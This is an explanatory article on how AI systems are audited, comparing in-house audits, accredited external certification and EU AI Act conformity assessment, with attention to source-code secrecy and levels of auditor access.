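# In-house and external audit of AI systems: source-code secrecy and independent assurance

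## Who audits an AI system, and what is kept from them

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a stated standard, which may be a law, a technical norm or the company's own promises. Audits cover systems that screen job applicants, price insurance, rank news and answer questions, and some laws now require these audits. A company's own staff can do the work with full access, but they are judging their employer. Outside auditors have less reason to be lenient, but they often cannot see the source code, the trained model or the data because the company treats them as secret. Some lawmakers leave the audit to the company and limit what it must disclose, while others require a registered or accredited outside auditor. Engineers and lawyers are trying to find ways for outsiders to examine secret material without taking it with them.

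Suppose a bank trains a model on its records of past borrowers to estimate how likely each new applicant is to default. The bank refuses the loan if the estimate is above a certain level. If people in one district complain of too many refusals, somebody has to find out whether they are right, and why.

### Audit, evaluation and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean a qualified party's systematic, evidence-based check of whether a company's statements are accurate or whether the company meets the standards that apply to it. An evaluation is any measurement of a system's properties. Sending the loan model ten thousand invented applications and counting the refusals is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the count with a rule and takes responsibility for the conclusion.

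People expect more from an audit than from an evaluation, but audits often fall short of that expectation. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, a 2026 scoping review of audits of systems built from several AI components, found that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role.

An audit should deliver assurance, which is a reasoned statement, backed by evidence, that a system or a company meets a stated standard. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, following business accounting, where an audit checks whether the records are accurate and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. In this sense an audit is one part of assurance, and the assurer needs interviews and internal documents as well as the system itself.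 Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out serious deception.

In-house and external audits differ in who employs the auditor, who receives the report and who can act on it. An in-house auditor is an employee, or a contractor who reports only to the company, and the report goes to managers or the board, who can change or withdraw the system the same day. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives the example of Amazon, where an internal review in 2015 stopped a résumé-screening system that discriminated. Managers and the board can also do nothing, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the results of internal audits rarely reach anyone outside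 the company. Some companies prefer not to know about problems in their systems. Cathy O'Neil, founder of the audit firm ORCAA, has said that lawyers most often turn the firm away because finding a problem they cannot fix would take away their "plausible deniability".

An external auditor neither built nor uses the system, and publishes the findings or reports them to others, such as a regulator or the company's customers. The auditor cannot fix the system, but those who read the findings can pressure the company to fix it by imposing a fine or taking their business elsewhere.

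Farley and Lansang reserve "external" for an outside auditor whom the company hires, and "third-party" for one it did not invite, such as a journalist or an academic. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a similar distinction and count regulators among the third parties. Most other writers use the two terms interchangeably, and for most purposes who receives the report matters more than this distinction. HireVue, which makes hiring software, commissioned ORCAA to audit one of its candidate assessments. HireVue controlled the report, and a non-disclosure agreement covered the full findings, so ORCAA could not answer critics who called the audit's narrow scope misleading.

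### What a company can withhold

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information that an auditor might draw on, from model weights to casual conversations with employees. For the bank's model the main items are these:

- source code: the program that prepares the records, trains the model and applies the cut-off;
- weights: the numbers the model learned in training;
- training data: the files on past borrowers;
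- documentation: the reasons for choosing these inputs, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the model;
- logs: each score, the version of the model that produced it, and whether a loan officer overrode it;
- internal test results, including the bad ones.

Public argument tends to settle on the source code, as if it held the answer. In a program that people wrote rule by rule, it does. A learned model is different, and a simple version of the loan model shows why. The code may do no more than compute

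p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the estimated probability of default, the x's are facts about the applicant, and b and the w's are the weights. Let x₁ be 1 for applicants from the complaining district and 0 for everyone else. If training sets w₁ to 0, the address makes no difference. If training sets it to 1.5, living in the district multiplies the estimated odds of default by about 4.5. The source code is the same in both cases. A large language model has billions of weights, and none of them is labelled "district".

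Training data alone are not enough to determine how a system will behave either. Cen and Alur note that the same data can yield many different models, depending on the settings, the learning method and the random numbers from which training starts. They say the same of the training procedure and of what they call the model's skeleton, meaning its structure without the weights. When the social network X released the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that half of a user's feed came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts, but they could not work out precisely how the system would behave. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) contrasts AI, where the data shape how a system functions, with computer security, where private data are mostly separate from how a system functions.

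Code is still worth reading because it reveals the developer's choices. Cen and Alur recount that, around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An auditor with access to the training procedure could have questioned the fivefold weight much earlier.

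### Levels of access

The usual terms for what an auditor may see come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added two categories, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | Test sets; hand-made attempts to provoke failures |
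| Grey-box | Also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind an output | A search for failures that those probabilities guide |
| De facto white-box | Can run any procedure on the model through an interface, but cannot copy the weights | Automated attacks that use the model's gradients (how its output shifts with small changes); study of its internal workings; further training to bring out hidden abilities |
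| White-box | Has the weights and all other internals | The same, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Has code, data, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a decision |

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every part. Outside-the-box access corresponds to the factory's files. It is a different kind of access rather than a higher level, because an auditor with all of a bank's documents but not its model cannot score applications, and the weights alone don't show how old the training records are.

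Researchers define "white-box access" differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data, while Cen and Alur include the source code but typically not the data. When a company announces a "white-box audit", readers therefore can't tell from that term alone what the auditor saw. Casper avoids this confusion by using "white-box access" only for access to the model.

### Why it is secret

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because the alternatives fit badly. A patent binds even a rival who invents the same thing independently, but the applicant has to disclose the invention. Copyright, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent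 Problem* (2026) explains, stops blatant copying of code but not a competitor who writes a new program to do the same job. Nobody can tell whether code qualifies as a trade secret without reading it, but the owner can object that reading it would endanger that status. In one dispute over a breathalyser, the supposedly proprietary code turned out to be mostly general algorithms that arguably did not qualify.

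A company can share a trade secret without losing legal protection if it takes reasonable steps to keep the information secret. The bank's own programmers read the code every day under a duty of confidence. An outside auditor can accept the same duty by contract, and a court can impose one through a protective order. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers on such terms. Publication ends the secrecy, and disclosure to someone who is free to pass the information on can end it too. The main concern is a breach, because a court can award damages but can't undo what a competitor has learned.

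The right is also not absolute. Farley and Lansang, following the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, cite decisions of 1919 and 1937 in which the US Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for makers of corn syrup and fertiliser. The fertiliser law required a chemical analysis on every package. They propose extending that reasoning to AI models, but this is not settled law.

Companies claim the legal status of trade secrecy, or withhold information in other ways, for several reasons, including competition. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms, to which design innovations contribute, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A description of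 the design is therefore worth money to a rival. The bank has the same interest on a smaller scale, since a competitor with its weights could score applicants without first losing money on bad loans to learn how.

Security is a separate reason for secrecy. Thieves could put stolen weights to harmful use, and people who know how a safeguard works can more easily get round it. In lending, the corresponding danger is that applicants who knew the model's weights could tailor their applications to score well. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) deals with a similar danger at a public agency that scores grant applications. Even if the agency runs its own model and has no commercial secret to guard, it must prevent applicants from working out the scoring logic, or they will write their applications to fit it.

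Privacy can also limit what an auditor sees. A bank may waive its own trade secrets, but it is not free to hand over borrowers' records as it likes, and data-protection law can restrict their transfer even to a trusted auditor. Withholding the records does not fully solve the problem, because releasing part of a model's weights, or allowing only queries, still carries a significant risk of exposing training data, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that outsiders can use ordinary query access to train imitations of leading models.

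These motives call for different precautions. A confidentiality duty with penalties addresses much of the competitive concern, security depends more on where the material is stored and who can copy it, and privacy may require removing names. None of these motives seems to rule out letting an outsider read the material on the company's premises and take away only notes. Bucknall and colleagues also mention less creditable motives, namely using opacity as a defence against copyright claims and the temptation to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another. An auditor who is refused access usually cannot tell which motive explains the refusal.

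### One loan model, three auditors

The bank's in-house auditor can open everything on the list. The training records may show that most defaults in the district date from a recession fifteen years ago. Farley and Lansang imagine a similar case at an insurer, whose model overcharges certain neighbourhoods because its data come from a time when many young drivers lived there. The in-house auditor can also see how much weight the model gives the address, compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and find out whether an earlier test had revealed the problem and who saw the result. The bank can then retrain the model. But a refused applicant must rely on the bank's own account of whether any of this happened.

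An outside auditor who can only query the bank's model can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the address. If the scores differ, the address affects the score, and the bank cannot dispute that. But the test does not reveal the cause, since old data and a real difference in current defaults would both produce the gap. The pairs also won't detect a model that ignores the address but penalises applicants who work for an employer where half the district works. Nor can the auditor be sure that the version being tested is the one used on real customers. If the queries run through the bank's computers, the bank can record the test applications and adjust the model to pass them, which is why Bucknall and colleagues argue that the auditor needs privacy too.

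An outside auditor with controlled access works at the bank, on a machine that allows no copying, under a confidentiality agreement that still permits publication of the conclusions. The auditor can now try to explain the result of the same paired test by looking up the weight on the address, checking the dates of the training records with the names removed, and matching the model's version number against the logs of live decisions. The public gets the finding and the grounds for it, but does not see the weights or any borrower's file. The auditor still has to establish that the bank has provided everything relevant, which Brundage and colleagues call a problem of completeness. An auditor who has spent three weeks at the bank may not know which files ought to exist, whereas an employee of ten years would.

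Few outsiders get the access that internal teams have. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties grey-box, regulators grey- or white-box, and academics and civil society black-box. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers largely decide who receives access and in what form, so outsiders depend on the goodwill of the company they are examining unless a law provides otherwise. The auditor with the most access is usually the least independent. The dispute is over whether a lack of access or a lack of independence does more damage, and whether an outsider can have enough of both without the company losing its secrets.

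## How in-house and accredited external audits are carried out

An in-house audit usually starts with a product that a company wants to launch or a risk that worries its board, while an accredited external audit starts when a company wants to be certified against a published standard. The two produce different kinds of result, and readers can easily take a certificate to mean more than it does.

### Auditing a product before launch

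Journalists and academics carried out many of the early audits of AI, usually on products already in use. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed that companies also audit their own systems during development, while they could still change or abandon them. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The industry had no general standard at the time, so their framework has auditors compare a system with the company's own AI principles.

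They illustrate the procedure with two invented clients of a consulting firm. One wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. The other wants software that screens for child abuse. The audit has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors read the product request, ask what the system is for and whom it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly touch the system itself.
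2. **Mapping.** They identify everyone who worked on the system, interview them, and start a table of possible failures, a method common in aerospace engineering. For the photo booth, the table includes autistic customers and people from cultures with different habits of smiling.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** Here "artifacts" means documents, chiefly a datasheet on the training data and a "model card" on the model's intended use and performance. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the product team write it, or write it themselves. The booth's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people in the training images are 45 or younger.
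4. **Testing.** The auditors try to provoke the failures in their table and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. The smile detector turns out to work less well for some groups.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers, and collect all the documents in a "design history file", which forms the basis of the final report.

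The photo booth can go ahead once the engineers have retrained the model on more varied faces and made the smile trigger optional. The company may have to cancel the child-abuse screening tool, because a missed case can lead to a child's death and a false alarm can break up a family.

Both clients are invented, so the examples show how the stages fit together but not whether a real company would give up a paying project on its auditors' advice. Raji and colleagues also leave open which systems need a full audit and how large a difference between groups is acceptable. The bank's auditors could complete all five stages and measure how much worse the loan model treats one district, but they would still have no agreed figure to compare it with.

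### A permanent audit department

Banks, listed companies and public bodies commonly have an internal audit department that works all year and examines the whole organisation. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how the developers of the most capable models could set one up. One reason to do so is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the gravest risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Under the Code, the company chooses the assessor.

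In this proposal, a chief audit executive runs the department and reports directly to the board, so the managers being audited do not control the report. The auditors should have access to any record, system or employee they need.

The in-house audit department first studies the company's strategy and its public safety commitments. It then lists the main risks and rates each for likelihood and impact. In a sample register, theft of the model's weights by a state scores 15, and misuse of an unreleased model by staff scores 8. Next, the auditors trace how each risk could lead to harm and which controls should prevent it. For the risk that somebody uses the model for a catastrophic cyberattack, the controls include tests of the model's hacking ability, the filter that blocks dangerous answers, the monitoring of users, the incident team, and the decision whether to release the model. The auditors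 can audit each of these. The chief audit executive turns the list into a plan, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. A sample plan allows 100 days for auditing the hacking tests, 100 for the filter and 80 for the incident team.

During fieldwork, the auditors check whether each control is adequately designed and whether it works in practice. Policies and manuals help them assess only the design. To find out whether the control works, they need incident records, interviews and often access to the technical systems. In one sample finding, routine deletion had removed conversations from the incident logs before investigators could read them. The audit report rates the finding, recommends a repair, and records management's response and who is responsible. The auditors later check that the repair was made.

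The confidence an audit report can offer depends on the evidence. Auditors can give "reasonable assurance" when they have enough evidence. If the company withholds technical material, Gomez and colleagues advise them to give only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing material affects their conclusions. In-house auditors may also lack some material, because giving more people access to the model's weights makes a leak more likely. A developer might restrict its most sensitive files to a few auditors, or to the chief audit executive alone.

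Timing audits is harder for AI developers than for most companies. High-risk areas are typically audited once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a finding about a model's behaviour can be out of date within months. They suggest more frequent audits of the fastest-changing risks, urgent reviews that take six to eight weeks, and automated checks of logs and access controls. Annual audits suit decision-making structures, which change slowly and are cheap to examine. But those structures can look sound while the technical controls fail. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

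### Employees, contractors or both

The company can staff the department with employees, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or combine the two. Employees know how the systems work in practice, can follow a repair over time, and keep secrets inside the company's own security arrangements. But outsiders may see an audit by employees as what Gomez and colleagues call "marking one's own homework". Good candidates are also scarce, because the people who best understand a safeguard are often the ones who designed it.

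An outside firm can start quickly and has established audit methods, but it knows less about the company and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consultancy. The company must also share secrets with it or accept a weaker audit. Some companies change their arrangements as they grow. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit department, moved to a mixed one, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

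Gomez and colleagues recommend that frontier developers use a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive controls the audit plan and the most sensitive files and brings in specialists for particular audits. This requires more coordination and may cause confusion over who is responsible for a finding. Their comparison relies on professional standards and experience in other industries, not on trials at AI companies, and they say the best arrangement for frontier developers still needs research.

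### From a standard to a certificate

In accredited certification, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standard. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that a certification body is competent and impartial. The certification body then audits the company and decides whether to issue a certificate. ISO does not issue certificates, so a company that advertises itself as "certified by ISO" is making a false claim.

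The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk controls and regular improvements through which an organisation governs the AI it builds, buys or uses. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to certifiers and adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025).

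The table of contents of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) shows the order of the work. The certification body settles the scope of the certificate, uses a mandatory annex to calculate the audit time, chooses a team and writes a plan. It then carries out the initial audit and decides whether to certify. Afterwards it conducts surveillance and periodic recertification, and it can order a special audit or suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate. Other clauses cover conflicts of interest, the auditors' technical competence, confidentiality, access to the company's documents, and appeals.

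Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 has moved beyond the pilot stage in several countries. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft, according to Sartoretto (2025) in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*. The council now assesses new applicants against the published text. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service has finished its pilot and handles applications as regular business, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers. In March 2026, BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier to hold British, Dutch and American accreditation.

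Some places still have few accredited certifiers. The joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had approved only four certifiers for the AI standard by September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

A certifier can also work without accreditation. ISO's *How to become a certification body* recommends following ISO/IEC 17021-1 but lets the certifier decide whether to seek accreditation. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, whose competence and impartiality nobody has independently checked. Costa's firm competes with them, but the warning is sound. Customers should check who issued a certificate and whether that issuer is accredited for the standard in question.

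### What a certificate covers

Suppose the bank applies for certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor would check whether the bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems, has made somebody responsible for the loan model, and has and follows a procedure for assessing the risk of discrimination. The auditor need not submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the address. The bank might have found the difference between districts in its own test, discussed it in the proper committee and recorded its reasons for accepting it. It could then have a working management system even though its model still penalises the district.

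Sartoretto describes ISO/IEC 42001 as intentionally general. The lesson of the Canadian pilot was to combine the standard, in higher-risk uses, with sector-specific rules that add testable criteria and specify how auditors choose their samples. For lending, such rules might set the largest permissible difference in error rates between groups and the number of past decisions to examine. Certification to the standard alone does not supply those figures.

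The same distinction applies in food safety. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000* warns that a certificate for a food company's management system does not certify its products or mean that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law.

Certifying a product requires a different kind of examination. The Canadian pilot had a separate track for AI products and services, based on ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. BSI also sells direct examinations of algorithms, models and datasets. Someone who wants to know whether the bank's loan model is fair needs evidence from such an examination, with the model's version and the fairness criterion stated.

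A management-system certificate still gives customers a reason to think that the bank knows which models it uses and has someone to handle complaints about them. The records it requires would also help a later auditor trace a fault. However, Equifax had similar documents and still failed to patch its servers.

### Accreditation, certification, registration and licensing

People often use these words interchangeably, but they describe different kinds of approval. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) distinguishes several of them, and the table also includes the state licence.

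| Approval | Who or what receives it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A firm that audits, tests or certifies | An authoritative body has found the firm competent, impartial and consistent |
| Certification | A management system, product, process or person | A certifier has found that it meets stated requirements |
| Registration | A person or firm | An official or professional body has entered the name on a list; the checks before entry vary |
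| State licence | A person or firm | The state permits work that would otherwise be illegal |

Registration may require an auditor to pass a demanding examination or only to fill in a form, so the register's rules matter. This includes California, which has chosen registration for AI auditors. Professional registration, as the UK government defines it, is demanding because an authority assesses the applicant's skills and experience against a professional standard. None of these approvals is evidence about a particular AI system unless the certifier examined that system.

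In 2025 the UK government considered how to raise the quality of AI assurance. It judged the market too young to benefit fully from accrediting firms or certifying their methods, and preferred to start with the people who do the work, through a code of ethics, a skills framework and eventually professional certification or registration. A consortium has since taken up the task, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* names BCS, the chartered institute for IT, as the lead on professional standards.

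### The two procedures compared

| | In-house audit | Accredited certification audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | In principle everything, though the company may restrict its most sensitive files | What the scope requires and the company provides; often no direct test of the model |
| Independence | Employees or contractors who answer to the board | A separate firm, which an accreditation body checks but the company pays |
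| Speed | Can begin during development; an urgent review takes six to eight weeks | Depends on the application, the audit and the certifier's decision |
| Cost | Permanent staff, and time from the teams under audit | Fees and preparation, which weigh more on small companies |
| Continuity | Can follow problems and repairs all year | Surveillance and recertification at intervals |
| Who learns of a bad result | The board and senior management | The company and the certifier; the public may see only that a certificate is absent, suspended or withdrawn |

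External auditors' access varies widely in practice. According to the UK government, assurance firms often struggle to obtain the information they need, because clients fear for their commercial secrets or have never kept proper records of their systems. Better confidentiality terms would help only with the first problem. An in-house auditor with enough authority can order a team to write the missing documents, as Raji and colleagues propose, while an external certifier can only refuse to certify the system.

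The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme for computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost. A product evaluation may take longer than an audit of a management system, so this is only a rough guide to how long ISO/IEC 42001 certification takes. But if certifying an AI model took that long, a developer that releases a major model every 110 days would have replaced the model before it was certified.

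The last row of the table matters most to people outside the company. Accredited certification gives the public an external auditor's conclusion but often little of the evidence for it. A missing certificate is weak evidence of a problem, because the company may have failed the audit, never applied or chosen another standard.

### Whether an employee can be independent

An auditor who finds that the loan model discriminates has to report this inside the company that pays the auditor's salary. The internal audit profession has long had rules to limit the resulting pressure, and the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) contain the current ones:

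- The board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, and approves the department's budget and audit plan.
- The chief audit executive can meet the board without management present, and must report any interference to it.
- Auditors may not assess activities for which they were previously responsible. The standards presume bias if the responsibility fell within the past 12 months.
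- At least every five years, a qualified outsider assesses the audit department or validates its self-assessment, and sends the full results directly to the board.

The accompanying guidance also warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, or on the number of problems they find. Under these rules, the bank's head of lending could not dismiss the chief audit executive over an awkward report, and a programmer who built the loan model in spring could not audit it in winter.

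Internal auditors can be independent of the managers they audit, but the claim that they can be independent of the company is much harder to defend. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors necessarily share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that the audit can turn into reputation management. Reporting to the board does not remove that interest, because the board also wants the company to succeed. Senior managers still advise the board on whom to appoint or remove as chief audit executive. The board only gives senior management its views on the chief audit executive's pay and performance review, and the executive often reports to a senior manager on administrative matters.

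Under the 12-month rule, much of the knowledge that would make an engineer useful in auditing a former project may be out of date by the time they are allowed to audit it. At the pace Gomez and colleagues describe, an AI developer releases about three major models a year. A shorter wait would keep the knowledge fresh but increase the risk that auditors defend their own work.

The rules also do little for outsiders. The five-year assessment covers the audit department, not the company's AI systems, and its results go to the board. The chief audit executive decides who receives a final report. Unless the law provides otherwise, the executive must consult lawyers or senior management, as required, before sending it outside the company. A board could read a critical report on the loan model and launch the model anyway without breaking these rules, and rejected applicants may never learn that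 the report exists.

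## Rules that keep the audit in-house or restrict disclosure, and the reasons given

Many lawmakers have not required an outside auditor, even though in-house audits often leave outsiders uninformed. The EU leaves most assessments of high-risk AI to the developer, and several trade agreements limit when a government may demand source code. American bank supervisors and Chinese data regulators also start from the company's own review. The legal texts are good evidence of what lawmakers chose, and sometimes of why, but they don't show whether companies examine themselves honestly.

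### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as medical devices. The others are uses that Annex III lists under eight points, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Credit scoring comes under point 5, so a bank that builds a loan model for customers in the EU has a high-risk system. The bank must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the model meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

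According to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, providers (the companies that develop the systems) themselves assess the high-risk systems listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* gives the procedure. The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the AI system in use match that documentation.

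No outsider reads the file at this stage, and the people doing the checks need not be independent of those who built the model. Annex VI has no equivalent of the internal audit profession's 12-month rule.

Lawmakers gave their reason in the European Commission's *Recital 125*, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles. They accepted that complex, risky systems call for an assessment procedure that involves outsiders, but noted that professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety and that these systems pose risks of a different nature. A body that can test a pacemaker may not know how to judge whether a loan model treats a district unfairly. The recital does not mention trade secrets or cost.

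Lawmakers also called the limit suitable "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 without a new Act of Parliament and Council, but it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough outside bodies could carry out the assessments.

Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical norms the EU recognises as proof of compliance, may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state designates. If the provider has applied the standards only in part, or if there are no such standards and no official specifications in their place, it must use a notified body.

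For AI in regulated products, the law on each product determines who assesses it. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains AI. If the product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

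The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products.

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Loan scoring, hiring and other uses in points 2 to 8 | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied the standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
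| AI in regulated products | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The amendments also exempt many existing systems. A private bank that starts using its loan model in November 2027 does not have to comply unless it later makes significant changes to the design. It is unclear whether retraining the model on data from newer borrowers would count as a significant change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

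### What notified bodies and authorities may see

When a notified body does assess a system under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant to the task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may also visit the premises where the provider develops the system, and it carries out periodic audits. However, it can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

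A loan model gets no such examination before launch, but a market surveillance authority can investigate it. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, this is normally the national financial supervisor when a regulated bank uses AI in its financial services. The supervisor has full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. It can see the source code only after a reasoned request that meets two conditions:

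- it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI;
- tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

If applicants in one district complain, the supervisor could investigate without the code, by examining the training records and comparing the model's scores with later repayments. The conditions would then spare the bank an unnecessary disclosure and hardly hinder the supervisor.

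They work less well when the fault lies in a choice that nobody wrote down. Facebook's formula for weighting emoji reactions was one such choice. An authority with incomplete documentation might not suspect that such a rule exists, and would struggle to explain why it needs the code. Article 74 also lists documentation, data and source code but not the model's weights, even though the weights would settle the question about the district more directly. The authority keeps its powers under the EU's general law on product surveillance, including the power to take samples and reverse-engineer them, which may partly make up for the omission.

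The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces the rule that the Commission, national authorities, notified bodies and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect the material they obtain and respect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance can read it.

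Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe an arrangement in which more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience under confidentiality. This does little for a rejected applicant, who depends on the authority to examine the right information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that companies can impede the Act's transparency duties by treating basic facts about how a system works as proprietary.

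The 2026 amendments also require equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights to request a provider's documentation under the Act from the market surveillance authority. The authority must respond without undue delay and ask the provider for the documentation if necessary. An equality body investigating the loan model would therefore start with the financial supervisor. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

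### Wider access to general-purpose models

The EU treats general-purpose models differently. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can perform many kinds of task. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to evaluate them to check compliance when the provider has supplied insufficient information, or to investigate serious EU-level risks from the most powerful models. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

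The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of this access, which may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators. This partly addresses Bucknall and colleagues' concern for the auditor's privacy. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede it.

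The provider cannot choose the experts or veto them, though it can object that they lack independence or competence. Before appointing an expert, the European Commission considers whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with an AI provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim document by document, and may treat the material as non-confidential if the company does not. This would discourage the excessive confidentiality claims that Oxford Law Blogs described, but only in those proceedings.

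The 2026 amendments give the AI Office similar powers over some complete AI systems. It now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of the largest online platforms. It can inspect premises, copy records, order companies to provide access to their systems, and appoint outside auditors to help monitor compliance. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment before sale, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment but must have notified bodies carry it out. The provider pays those bodies directly.

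A regulated bank's loan model remains under the financial supervisor's oversight. EU law lets outsiders read the weights of a leading chatbot, but leaves the first assessment of a system that refuses loans entirely to its maker. Self-assessment is a routine check on every new high-risk system in its class, whereas an evaluation under Article 92 happens only when the AI Office decides to conduct one. The rules establish the Commission's legal power but don't show how often it will use it.

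### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

A country that wants auditors to read source code may have promised in a trade agreement not to require companies to disclose it. Governments added these clauses because software companies feared that a state might demand their code as a condition of entering its market and then pass it to local competitors.

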